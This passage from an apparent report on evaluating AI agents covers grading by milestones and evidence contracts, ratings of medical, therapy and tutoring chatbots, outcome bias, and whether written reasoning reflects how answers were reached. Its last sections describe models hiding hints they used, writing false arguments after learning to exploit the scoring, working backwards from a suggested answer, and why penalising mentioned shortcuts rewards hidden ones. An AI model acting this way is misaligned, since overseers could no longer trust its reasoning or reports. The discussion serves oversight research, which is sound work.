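Gritta and colleagues reduce this problem by making the questions as independent as possible, so that an agent that misses one step can still earn points for later ones. Many of their questions also accept any of several tools. They recommend that people examine runs where the answer and the compliance score don't match, since the agent may have found a new route. This makes unfair scores easier to notice, but the agent still loses the points.

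A second solution is to start from several plans. *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had a language model write several plans for each task and kept a milestone only if more than half of the valid plans included it. This removes steps that only one plan needs, but a step that most plans share may still be unnecessary. If four plans use a race calendar to find a date and the fifth uses the race report, looking up the calendar remains a milestone, and an agent that follows the fifth plan misses it. The model is also least likely to include good but unusual approaches in its plans.

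Evaluators can also check the evidence an agent used without prescribing the order of its steps. In *GroundEval*, for example, a contract for each task lists what the agent must check and which sources are off limits. One question was whether anyone had created a certain page on a company's internal site. The page existed, but the agent answered that nobody had created it. Two model judges that saw only the question and the answer scored the answer 0.90 and 0.85, but the contract's check of the log showed that the agent had never retrieved the page.

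An answer key would also have caught this mistake, because the answer was wrong. The contract is more useful when an agent correctly reports that no page exists but hasn't searched for one. A human reviewer still has to check that the contract lists every place the agent must search, because the software drafts it from an observed run and can leave out sources that the run never touched.

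## Ratings by trained observers in medicine, therapy and teaching

Doctors, therapists and teachers also do work that can be done well in more than one way. These professions use performance assessment, in which trained observers rate a live or recorded performance against set criteria. Researchers have now used several of these assessments to evaluate AI systems. Some studies also measured what happened to the patient or pupil, so it is possible to check whether good ratings went with good results.

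### How a structured clinical examination works

Medical schools test practical skills with the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE). *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual format. Candidates go through a series of timed stations, often 8 to 12. At each station, an actor plays a patient with particular symptoms, and the candidate has a task such as taking a history or making a diagnosis. A trained examiner watches and marks the performance. All candidates meet the same patients, and the examiners know the right diagnosis because it is in the script.

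Examiners can use a checklist, a global rating or both. If the patient has chest pain, one checklist item might be whether the candidate asked if the pain spreads to the arm. A candidate who rushes through every question on the list gets full marks even if she ignores the answers. A global rating is an overall judgement of how well she took the history. It can take her inattention into account, but it depends more on the examiner.

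### AMIE and the physicians

Google built AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) from a language model to hold medical conversations. Tu and colleagues compared it with 20 primary care physicians in an examination modelled on the OSCE. *Nature* published the study in 2025, but the figures below come from the January 2024 preprint.

The study used 149 scenarios from Canada, India and the UK. For each one, a patient actor held two text chats of up to 20 minutes, one with AMIE and one with a physician, in random order and without being told which was which. After each chat, AMIE or the physician listed three to ten possible diagnoses, then recommended tests, treatment and follow-up.

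Two groups rated the results:

- The patient actors rated 26 aspects of the conversation, many of them from a questionnaire that British doctors use to collect feedback from patients.
- Specialist physicians rated 32 aspects, including the history-taking, the handling of the patient's concerns, the diagnoses and the plan. Some of their scales came from a practical examination run by the Royal College of Physicians.

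The actors rated AMIE significantly higher on 24 of their 26 scales, and the specialists did so on 28 of their 32. AMIE's diagnoses were also more accurate, whether the specialists counted only its first suggestion or the whole list. However, a further analysis makes it doubtful that one result explains the other.

When Tu and colleagues had AMIE make diagnoses from transcripts of the physicians' conversations, it was about as accurate as when it used its own. Evidently the physicians had collected the information AMIE needed, and AMIE's advantage was in interpreting it. Yet the specialists had rated AMIE higher on every scale for the conversation itself, and the four scales without a significant difference all concerned diagnosis and management. The qualities the specialists preferred in AMIE's conversations therefore didn't make them more useful for diagnosis. A model judge scored these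 diagnoses, although its results elsewhere in the study were close to the specialists'.

The specialists could also see the correct diagnosis, and the same specialist rated both the conversation and the diagnoses. A halo effect could therefore have raised AMIE's ratings for conversation, but the study can't show by how much.

Text chat probably put the physicians at a disadvantage. They were more used to telephone or video consultations and had only two practice sessions with the chat interface, whereas Google had trained AMIE for this kind of conversation. They also couldn't use their voices or see the patient. The actors may have described their symptoms more clearly than real patients would. Tu and colleagues warn that the study doesn't represent usual medical practice, and that the validity of the OSCE itself has significant limits.

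Google has since extended the examination. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) added images such as skin photographs and ECGs. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* covered 100 cases, each spanning several visits, and specialists judged AMIE's management reasoning no worse than that of 21 physicians.

### AMIE with real patients

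In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients chatted with it up to five days before an urgent appointment. Their doctors received the transcript, including AMIE's list of possible diagnoses. In October 2026, *The Lancet* published a peer-reviewed study of AMIE in the clinic, which Schaekermann (2026) announced in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*.

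A physician watched every chat and could stop it if, for example, the patient became distressed or the advice seemed dangerous, but no physician had to. By the 3/n rule, 100 chats without a stop suggest that the rate of such stops is below about 3 in 100 for similar patients. The clinic had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded mental health complaints. Supervisors added to or corrected three conversations according to Brodeur and colleagues, and as many as six according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026).

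Eight weeks later, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's output read each patient's records and settled on a final diagnosis. For the 98 patients who kept their appointments, AMIE's list included that diagnosis in 90 percent of cases, and its first suggestion matched in 56 percent. But the patient's own doctor may have read AMIE's list before writing in those records. In 52 cases no test confirmed the diagnosis, so an AMIE suggestion that the doctor adopted could have counted as correct. In the 46 cases that a test confirmed, AMIE's accuracy was somewhat lower but still high.

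Physicians also rated the conversations, almost always favourably. On any one criterion, at most three conversations were rated borderline, and the few unfavourable ratings concerned gaps in the patient's medical, family or medication history. Since AMIE's first suggestion was wrong in 43 cases, most of those conversations must have been rated well too. The raters may still have been right, because a doctor can take an excellent history and still need a blood test to reach the diagnosis. But when nearly every conversation is rated highly, the ratings don't help a patient or doctor spot the cases where AMIE is mistaken. AMIE's uncertainty fell by a similar amount whether or not its final list was right, so its confidence didn't help either.

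Other physicians compared the diagnoses and plans without being told who had written them, and found AMIE's and the doctors' similar in overall quality. The doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective. The doctors had the advantage of seeing the patient, and often of reading AMIE's transcript first.

Tu and colleagues cite research linking good clinical interviews by human doctors with accurate diagnosis, patient satisfaction and better health. These are associations, and doctors who interview well may also be more knowledgeable or more careful. The Boston study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AMIE's interviews improved anyone's health. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* describes a randomised trial with the US healthcare provider Included Health that could provide such a comparison.

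### Rating a therapist's session

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) helps patients notice and change thoughts and habits that keep them unwell. Assessors often use the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale to rate how well a therapist conducts it. *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024), which compares human and model counsellors, calls the scale the most widely used measure of competence in CBT. The scale has 11 items, each scored from 0 (incompetent) to 6 (excellent), for a maximum of 66. Some items, such as understanding the patient and working with her as a partner, would suit almost any therapy. Others, such as agreeing an agenda at the start and setting homework, are specific to CBT's structure.

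Trials of CBT use the scale to check fidelity, which is whether the therapists delivered CBT. A therapist can deliver the treatment faithfully to a patient who doesn't improve.

Several teams have had a model rate chatbots on the scale. *Fine-Tuning Open-Weight Language Models to Deliver Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* (2024) notes that researchers had validated the scale only with human raters. The study also widened each item's range to 1–10, so its scores can't be compared directly with those of human therapists.

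*TherapyGym* (2026) compared eight models, each acting as therapist to ten simulated patients. All eight scored poorly on the agenda and homework items. The low scores could reflect a real weakness, but the therapist had only five turns per conversation to agree an agenda, discuss a problem and set homework. Both items also depend on a session having a beginning and an end, which many chatbot conversations lack.

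A high rating can be just as hard to interpret. *Mind Companion* (2026) had raters compare human therapists' replies with those of a chatbot meant to follow Acceptance and Commitment Therapy, which teaches people to accept difficult feelings and act on their values. The raters judged 90 percent of the chatbot's replies consistent with the therapy's principles, but only 38 percent of the therapists' replies. However, they saw just ten pairs of replies, and seven of the eleven raters had basic knowledge of the therapy or none. People who know a therapy mainly by its vocabulary may give high marks to a reply that uses it. A model judge's ratings correlated strongly with the raters', but that agreement doesn't make up for their inexperience.

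### A trial that measured symptoms

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) measured whether people got better when given access to Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College. The trial randomly assigned 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either to get access to Therabot or to join a waiting list.

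On average, depressive symptoms fell by 51 percent among Therabot's users, anxiety symptoms by 31 percent and concerns related to eating disorders by 19 percent, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). These are changes over time, and some users would have improved without treatment. Comparing them with people on the waiting list makes it possible to subtract that improvement, but not to separate the effect of Therabot's methods from the effect of having something to talk to or expecting to feel better. The results also apply to Therabot under supervision. Brodeur and colleagues note that staff monitored all its replies and contacted patients when a reply was inappropriate or there was an immediate safety concern.

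Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that users said they could trust Therabot about as much as a mental health professional. The trial therefore found both a good rating and a good outcome, but the patients gave the rating, and they rated trust, not competence in CBT. The studies that used the therapy scale rated other chatbots, mostly with simulated patients who had no symptoms to relieve. To learn whether the scale predicts recovery, researchers could rate a sample of each Therabot user's conversations and test whether users with better-rated conversations improved more. Even if they did, the reason might be that patients who were already recovering made the conversations go better.

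### An AI tutor's messages and what pupils learned

In teaching, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial that collected both kinds of evidence. It involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools, who used Eedi's website for practising mathematics. When a pupil got the first question in a unit wrong, the website gave help before letting them try again. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to written hints and 74 to tutoring by chat. They then randomly assigned each tutoring session to either a human tutor or LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching. In the LearnLM sessions, a human tutor checked every message.

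The supervising tutors had to revise any LearnLM draft that they would not be happy to send themselves. They approved 76.4 percent of the 3,617 drafts with at most a trivial change, such as deleting an emoji. A later review found five factual errors and nothing harmful.

The pupils' results were as follows:

| Help received | Right on second try | Right on any later try in the unit | Right on first question of next unit |
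|---|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, supervised | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

LearnLM's drafts received good ratings, and its pupils did at least about as well as the human tutors' pupils. Its pupils led by 5.5 points on the next unit, but the 95 percent interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points, so there may be no real difference. The LearnLM team estimates a 93.6 percent probability that supervised LearnLM was better.

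The choice of outcome matters as much as the rating. On the second try, pupils with a human tutor were 26 points ahead of those given a hint. On the next unit, where nobody had just helped them, the lead was under 5 points. An evaluator who looked only at the second try would have greatly overestimated how much pupils learned from the tutoring. The next unit is also a short-term measure, since pupils could reach it minutes later.

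The trial can't show whether the messages tutors approved taught pupils more than the rejected ones would have, because no pupil saw a rejected draft. The pupils' results reflect LearnLM and its supervisors together. Depending on how well the tutors judged, their changes may have prevented harm, made no difference or made things worse. Sending pupils a random sample of rejected but harmless drafts would help settle this.

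All five tutors interviewed praised LearnLM's Socratic questions, which lead pupils to find their own mistakes. But 44.3 percent of the tutors' edits were to the pace of the conversation, often because LearnLM kept asking such questions after the pupil had lost patience. A rater who saw only one message could approve a question that a rater who had followed the whole conversation might consider excessive.

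### Bedside manner

Ratings of empathy raise a particular problem with AI systems. When a doctor tells a patient that the past few weeks must have been frightening, she has probably been listening, and a rater can reasonably treat the remark as a sign of attention. A language model can easily produce the same remark, and Google built AMIE to make such remarks. In AMIE's simulated training conversations, a copy of the model acted as critic and gave feedback on whether the simulated doctor showed empathy. In the 2024 examination, AMIE revised each reply before sending it, using criteria that included empathy.

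The remark may still help the patient. Someone who feels understood may be less anxious, or may mention a symptom she would otherwise have kept to herself. The actors wrote about as many words to the physicians as to AMIE, despite AMIE's higher ratings, which suggests that they did not give AMIE fuller answers. This is weak evidence about real patients, because an actor with a script has no embarrassing symptom to hold back.

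AMIE's replies were also longer and better organised than the physicians'. Tu and colleagues suggest that this could make AMIE seem to have spent more time on them, and patients tend to be more satisfied when doctors give them more time. The empathy ratings may therefore partly reflect the length of the replies.

AMIE lost this advantage when the consultations were spoken. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared a newer version of AMIE with ten physicians on 100 scenarios over video calls. The actors preferred how AMIE assessed and explained their conditions, but they preferred the physicians for building rapport and partnership, even though the physicians had to keep their cameras off to make the comparison fair to AMIE, which had no face. The system, the physicians and the scenarios had all changed since 2024, so the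 use of voice may not be the only reason for the reversal.

In the Boston clinic, physicians reading the transcripts gave AMIE higher marks than the patients did on the same scales. The patients were most often neutral about its honesty and about whether it would keep their information confidential. Both are hard to judge from polite wording. Many of the patients interviewed still described AMIE as empathetic. In the British schools, 19.5 percent of the tutors' edits changed the tone or persona of LearnLM's messages. One tutor thought its emojis seemed "a bit fake" and said pupils noticed. Another liked to greet a pupil she had helped before, which LearnLM couldn't do because it had no record of earlier sessions.

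Evaluators can test attention more directly by giving the doctor something to notice. Nagda and colleagues wrote visible and audible signs of illness into their scenarios. Physicians who assessed the calls rated AMIE at least as highly as the human doctors for physical observation and examination, though AMIE still had trouble with subtle signs of emotion.

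## What a process rating adds once the result is known

An evaluator usually knows whether a run passed and what it cost before anyone rates the process. Whether the rating is worth the extra time or computing power depends on what it adds to that information. Incremental validity is how much a new measure improves prediction over the measures already available. In 1963, the psychologist Lee Sechrest recommended that new tests be shown to have it.

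A process rating can correlate with how well code works without adding anything to the test results, so correlation is a weaker standard. Suppose a model judge gives 5 out of 5 to every run that passed its tests and 2 to every run that failed. If code that passes usually works well for its users, the ratings will correlate with how well it works, but an evaluator could make the same predictions from the test results alone.

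Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, measured the incremental validity of process ratings for agents:

gain from rating = accuracy using result, cost and rating − accuracy using result and cost

"Accuracy" here means how well a rating predicts a later consequence that neither the agent nor the judge could see. If the judge could see the consequence, the rating might match it only because the judge had copied it.

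### A hidden check on 1,255 runs

The agents had to write a regression test for a software bug, meaning a test that fails while the bug is present and passes once the bug is fixed. They had the bug report and the faulty code, and could try out drafts on that code, but they did not have the fix. Three open models from the Qwen3 family, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, produced 1,255 trajectories on 158 tasks from seven Python projects.

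Yan and colleagues got the visible result by running each submitted test once on the faulty code. A good test should fail there, and 722 did. Another 186 passed, 232 didn't run, and in 115 cases the agent submitted nothing. But a test can also fail for reasons unrelated to the bug, so the researchers added a hidden check. They ran each test on the fixed code, where it should pass, and repeated that run. They also ran it on the faulty code with an unrelated change, where it should still fail. Of the 722 tests, only 208 (29 percent) met every condition.

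A model judge read each trajectory and rated it from 1 to 5 on five aspects, such as reproduction and specificity. Yan and colleagues averaged the five ratings, then fitted a statistical model to six of the projects and used it to predict the hidden results in the seventh. They repeated this for each project.

They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If two successes score 4 and 2 and three failures score 3, 1 and 1, the success scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

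With the largest judge, which had 32 billion parameters, the results were:

| Information used for the prediction | AUC |
|---|---|
| Visible result | 0.668 |
| Visible result and rating | 0.820 |
| Visible result and cost | 0.826 |
| Visible result, cost and rating | 0.876 |
| Visible result, cost and eight behaviour counts | 0.827 |
| Visible result, cost, eight behaviour counts and rating | 0.847 |

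Adding the rating to the result and the run length (measured in words, turns and time) raised the AUC by 0.050 (95 percent interval 0.013 to 0.095), which means the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 17.4 to 12.4 percent. The rating alone had an AUC of 0.728, so much of the information in it was already available from the result and the run length. Run length improved on the visible result about as much as the rating did, and it is free to record.

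The four smaller judges gained between 0.014 and 0.023, none of it distinguishable from zero. Letting the 14-billion-parameter judge reason before scoring made its ratings more accurate on their own but did not increase its gain. The intervals for the smaller judges reach as high as 0.065, so these judges may have added something. Yan and colleagues therefore compared the judges directly on the same runs, and the largest beat each of the others by 0.027 to 0.036. They found a similar pattern in Google's Gemma family, where a 27-billion-parameter judge gained 0.049 and two smaller ones gained almost nothing.

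The eight behaviour counts included how many files the agent read, how often it searched and how often it ran a test. When the prediction included these counts, the gain from adding the rating fell to 0.020. Yan and colleagues conclude that simple counts can recover most of what the judge adds.

The table doesn't support that conclusion very well. If the counts contained most of the judge's information, adding them should have raised the AUC towards 0.876, but it rose by only 0.001. The rating's gain shrank mainly because the model with all the inputs predicted worse than the one without the counts. This can happen when a model has many inputs and few successes to learn from, since patterns it picks up in some projects may not hold in another. Counts are easy to log, but this result doesn't show that they can replace a judge.

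### When the rating was useful

The rating helped most when the visible result was least informative. Among the 722 tests that failed on the faulty code as they should, 42.0 percent of those rated above the median passed the hidden check, compared with 17.2 percent of the rest. The gain was also larger for the smallest agent, at 0.110, because its hidden results were hard to predict from the visible result and cost. For the other two agents it was 0.020 and 0.012, neither distinguishable from zero. The overall gain of 0.050 is an average over these three agents and may not hold for a different set.

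Yan and colleagues removed differences in difficulty by comparing 46 pairs of runs by the same agent on the same task, with the same visible result but different hidden results. The judge rated the successful run higher in 26 pairs, lower in 9, and the same in 11. Even so, the ratings hardly helped the researchers choose the best of several attempts at a task. They were more useful for deciding which runs to distrust.

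The evidence is narrow. All the agents and judges were small open models, far weaker than the leading models of 2026, and every task was to write a regression test. Stronger judges might notice more, though stronger agents might also leave less for them to notice. Two projects accounted for 190 of the 208 hidden successes, and a third had only one success in 295 runs, so there is little evidence that the predictions carry over to new projects. The hidden check was also automatic, so it can't show whether the ratings predict other things that matter, such as whether a project's maintainers would accept the test.

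### Telling the judge the result

Yan and colleagues also had the 32-billion-parameter judge rate the same runs after telling it the visible result. The AUC of its ratings alone rose from 0.728 to 0.831. The visible result was useful information because every test that passed the hidden check was among the 722 that had failed on the faulty code.

But the informed ratings improved on result and cost by only 0.056, compared with 0.050 for the uninformed ratings. Most of the improvement in the informed ratings' own accuracy came from the result, which the evaluator already had. If she looked only at that accuracy, she would overrate the informed judge, and if she averaged the ratings with the pass rate, she would count the result twice.

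Other changes to the evidence had less effect on this judge. Showing it the real fix raised its AUC by 0.016, and hiding the output of the agent's tools lowered the AUC by 0.010, but neither difference is distinguishable from zero. When the tool output was hidden, the judge could still read the agent's own account of its work and may have relied on it.

Showing a judge more material helps on some tasks and hurts on others. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that, across three model judges and seven benchmarks, the material shown to the judge mattered more than the choice of judge. A correct reference answer helped judges mark questions with a single right answer. For news summaries, adding a correct reference summary undid most of the benefit of showing the judge the original article. A process rating is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator reports both which model gave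 it and what that model was shown.

### Outcome bias in people

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate the same decision worse after a bad result, even when the result adds nothing to what the rater knows about the decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have an operation that would relieve the pain and extend his life expectancy by five years but killed 8 percent of patients. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Seven of the last eight students said that results shouldn't count, but their ratings were still biased.

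In another experiment, the worse result followed the better decision. A student drew cards on behalf of herself and the participant, and each red card won them both $20. She drew first from a deck with an unknown mix of colours, then switched to a deck that was half red. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck has fewer reds, and less sense after a red one. Yet when both draws won, 13 participants became more willing to let her choose for them again and 1 became less willing. When both draws lost, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

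Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one result. Ratings of the physician's decision averaged 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision, the difference was 0.77. Unlike Baron and Hershey's students, most of these people thought the result should count. The 44 who did not were still biased by it, with average ratings of 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure. Because everyone learned a result, the study can't show whether success raised the ratings, failure lowered them, or both.

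### Outcome bias in models

A model may not share this bias, even when researchers ask it to imitate people who do. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans about a similar operation twice and found outcome bias both times. They then gave GPT-4.1-mini each person's answers to other questions and had it predict that person's rating. The predicted ratings were favourable whether or not the operation succeeded. The model therefore imitated people poorly on this question, but this result does not show how it would rate an agent's work.

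*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether bad luck affects what models learn from a run. Eleven models chose between two tools, one with a recorded success rate of 80 to 93 percent and the other with 50 to 70 percent. After the better tool had failed by chance, each model wrote a lesson for future runs. A new session of the same model then read the lesson and the full record before picking a tool. On average, the models picked the worse tool 11.6 percent of the time after reading the lesson, compared with 0.4 percent after reading an irrelevant note. The rate after reading the lesson was 39.1 percent for Qwen 3.8 Max and zero for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

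Some of those choices may have been reasonable, since a recent failure can mean that a tool is currently broken. The effect was about 18 percentage points when the record left this possibility open and 4 points when it stated that failures were independent. The models were choosing tools rather than rating decisions, so this is only indirect evidence about their ratings.

Model judges can also make the opposite mistake and overlook a bad process because the result is good. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists this among their known biases as "fallacy oversight", in which the judge ignores errors in the reasoning and considers only whether the final answer is right. That would be a serious fault in a judge of mathematical solutions, because right answers to the hardest problems often follow wrong steps.

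### Keeping the result from the rater

Asking raters to disregard the result isn't enough, because it still biases people who believe they should disregard it. Nakayashiki added an instruction to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand, and the models still picked the worse tool 7.5 percent of the time. Having the rater record a rating before learning the result is safer. The evaluator can then combine the rating with the result without counting the result twice.

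Rating an agent's process without knowing the result is difficult because the trajectory often reveals how the run turned out. Even the "uninformed" judge in Yan and colleagues' study could read the output when an agent tried its draft test on the faulty code, so it could often guess the visible result. An evaluator can remove the end of the trajectory, but this may also remove the steps that most need rating.

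The result can also be fair evidence about the process. Baron and Hershey point out that if a rater doesn't know what the decision maker knew, a bad result is a reason to suspect a bad decision. They gave raters all the relevant information so that this reason wouldn't apply. A trajectory contains much of what an agent knew, but leaves out its internal computation. A reviewer looking for cheating also needs to know which runs passed, as CAISI's reviewers do. To get both an unbiased rating and a search for cheating, an evaluator can ask for the rating first and then reveal the score.

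### Reasons that don't depend on prediction

A process rating with no incremental validity can still help a developer fix an agent. A developer who already knows that a refund went wrong may learn nothing more about the outcome from the rating, but she still needs to find the step that caused the error. In the simulated support desk of *trajectory-judge*, the model that checked every step named the exact faulty step for 84 percent of the faults it detected. In some of the remaining cases, the run had stopped too early and the scoring didn't accept the missing next action as an answer.

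Steps that matter for their own sake, such as the identity check before a refund, are also worth rating even if skipping them never predicts a wrong payment.

Assigning responsibility is a different purpose from judging the quality of thinking. Baron and Hershey asked about the quality of thinking and avoided the word "responsible", because it can be reasonable to punish someone more for a worse accident. It is often hard to find out what a driver knew, so severe damage is a clue to how careless she was. With an agent, investigators can look for more direct evidence in the trajectory. If a refund went to an impostor, the log may show that the agent skipped the identity check, or that it ran the check and a faulty tool confirmed the wrong person. The result is the same in both cases, but the agent's developer would have to correct the first fault and the tool's maker the second.

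## Whether written reasoning shows how an answer was reached

An agent's trajectory usually contains written reasoning between tool calls. An agent might write "the order number failed, so I will search by email" and then search by email. A rater can see the search, but the text is her only direct evidence of why the agent ran it. Psychologists rely on similar evidence when they ask people to talk through a problem, and they have argued for decades about when to believe it.

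### Thinking aloud

In a think-aloud study, a person says whatever passes through her mind while she works on a task, and researchers analyse the recording. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon set out when such a record can be trusted, first in a 1980 paper and then in their book *Protocol Analysis*:

- The person speaks while she works or immediately afterwards, before she forgets.
- The experimenter asks her to voice her thoughts, not to explain or justify them, because explaining takes extra thought and can change how she works.
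- The thoughts have her attention. A fluent reader can't report how she recognises a word, because she does it automatically.

Fox, Ericsson and Best combined 94 studies in 2011 to test whether talking during a task changes how people do it. Thinking aloud slowed people down but had almost no effect on their accuracy. People who had to explain their reasoning did better than people who worked in silence, so their explanations did not describe how they would have worked in silence.

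Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 paper *Telling More Than We Can Know* collected the best-known evidence against relying on people's explanations of their own behaviour. In one study, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40 percent chose the one on the far right and only 12 percent the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour from general beliefs about what causes such behaviour, since people who had only read a description of an experiment tended to name the same causes as its participants.

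Ericsson and Simon replied that these participants had to say why they had done something, often after the event. If a shopper never thought about position, she had no memory of it to report. On this view, people can often say what they were thinking but may be wrong about what influenced them.

A model's written reasoning meets the first condition because the model writes it before the answer. Whether it meets the others is less clear. Thinking aloud hardly changes a person's accuracy, but writing out the steps can raise a model's accuracy considerably, because the model reads its own text as it goes on and uses it to reach the answer. But developers also train models on human explanations, so a model can describe a textbook method without having used it. An evaluator who asks for reasons after the answer is in the same position as the researchers who questioned the shoppers.

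Test developers use think-aloud studies to gather response-process evidence. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) defines this as evidence that the mechanisms producing the answers are the ones assumed when interpreting the score. If a score is meant to show that pupils can simplify fractions, the developer should check that they divide the top and bottom by the same number rather than striking out matching digits. The professional standards for educational and psychological testing list response processes as one of several sources of validity evidence.

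A model that takes the test needs the same check, and it may fail in ways a person wouldn't. Lin gives the example of a model that favours the first or last option in a multiple-choice question because of how its network weights positions in the text. Like the shoppers, the model might then write a good reason for an option it picked because of its position.

### Faithful, plausible and useful

Faithfulness is how far a text reflects what produced the answer. Plausibility is how convincing the text is to a reader. Benny's account of how he turned fractions into decimals was faithful, but no mathematician would find the method plausible. A pupil who strikes out the 6s in 16/64 and then tells her teacher that she divided by 16 gives a plausible but unfaithful account. A rater can judge plausibility from the text alone but needs other evidence to judge faithfulness.

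Reasoning can also be useful for oversight without being fully faithful. Researchers call this monitorability. Following earlier work, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) defines it as "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions". For example, a coding agent might write that it will disable an assertion because the assertion is out of date, when it has no reason to think so. The stated reason is false, but a monitor can still predict that the agent will disable the assertion.

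AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses the word more broadly, to mean how well people can tell what a system is doing from any available evidence, including its actions. A system with unfaithful reasoning could still be monitorable in this sense if its logs were clear enough.

An evaluator may want to know why a model gave an answer or which steps it took, and *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* separates these two questions. A solution might accurately list every step of a calculation but omit that the model chose the method because the user had suggested it.

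### Hints that models used and didn't mention

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes a test of whether models disclose what influenced their answers. Researchers gave two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Some hints were correct and others deliberately wrong. One hint was a statement that a professor favoured a certain option, and another presented the answer as information obtained through unauthorised access.

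When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers looked for any mention of the hint in its reasoning. Claude mentioned it 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. For the hint about unauthorised access, which an overseer would especially want to know about, the rates were 41 percent for Claude and 19 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

The models' reasoning was longer on average when they didn't mention the hint, so they weren't leaving it out to save space. They also mentioned it less often on harder questions. Training Claude to get right answers on difficult mathematics and programming problems initially made it mention the hint more often, but the rate levelled off at 28 percent on one set of questions and 20 percent on another.

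In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing a wrong answer that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose it more than 99 percent of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint in less than 2 percent of cases. Some wrote false arguments for the wrong answer instead. A rater who read those arguments might have thought the models made the mistakes out of ignorance, when they had learned to exploit the scoring.

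These rates come from models released in early 2025, and a hint that gives away the answer is an unusual case. The model has nothing to work out, so it has no practical need to write about the hint. Agents that break into a system or plan a long task usually have more to work out. The experiment shows that a reason's absence from the text is poor evidence that it played no part, but it doesn't measure how often the text misleads a monitor about what an agent is doing.

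### Adding one way and explaining another

Faithfulness is easier to judge when researchers can look inside the network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. They found two routes running at the same time. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other worked out its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Combining the two results gave 95.

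When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. They had seen a different calculation in the network, although the method it described also gives the right answer and any teacher would accept it. The model had probably learned the explanation from human texts and the calculation from practice at predicting the answer.

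Ericsson and Simon put the least trust in explanations given after the answer. But the same study found that the model could also misreport how it was reaching an answer while still working on the problem. The researchers asked it to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5 and round down, and told it that someone had worked this out by hand and got 4. The model couldn't calculate the cosine. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 is 4, as if it had started from the cosine. The researchers looked inside the network and found that it had started from the suggested answer and worked backwards to 0.8.

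A marker checking the steps would find the multiplication correct and might reject the cosine only after looking it up. The written solution to a third problem, which asked for the square root of 0.64, looks similar but is faithful, because the model did work out 0.8 as it claimed.

An easier test changes the written reasoning but not the network. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then checked whether the final answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on the altered steps. How often the answer changed varied widely across tasks and model sizes. The test can show that an answer depends on the text, but the cosine solution could pass it, because replacing 0.8 with 0.6 might well change the answer.

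### When training scores the reasoning

Developers might try to discourage bad behaviour by penalising a model whenever its reasoning mentions it. The arithmetic of rewards shows why this can go wrong. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 point, an honest attempt that fails earns 0, and the penalty for writing about the shortcut is 0.6:

| What the model does | Points |
|---|---|
| Tries honestly and fails | 0 |
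| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 0.4 |
| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | 1 |

The model gets the highest reward by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. Raising the penalty to 2 would make taking the shortcut and discussing it openly worse than failing honestly, but taking it without mentioning it would still get the highest reward.

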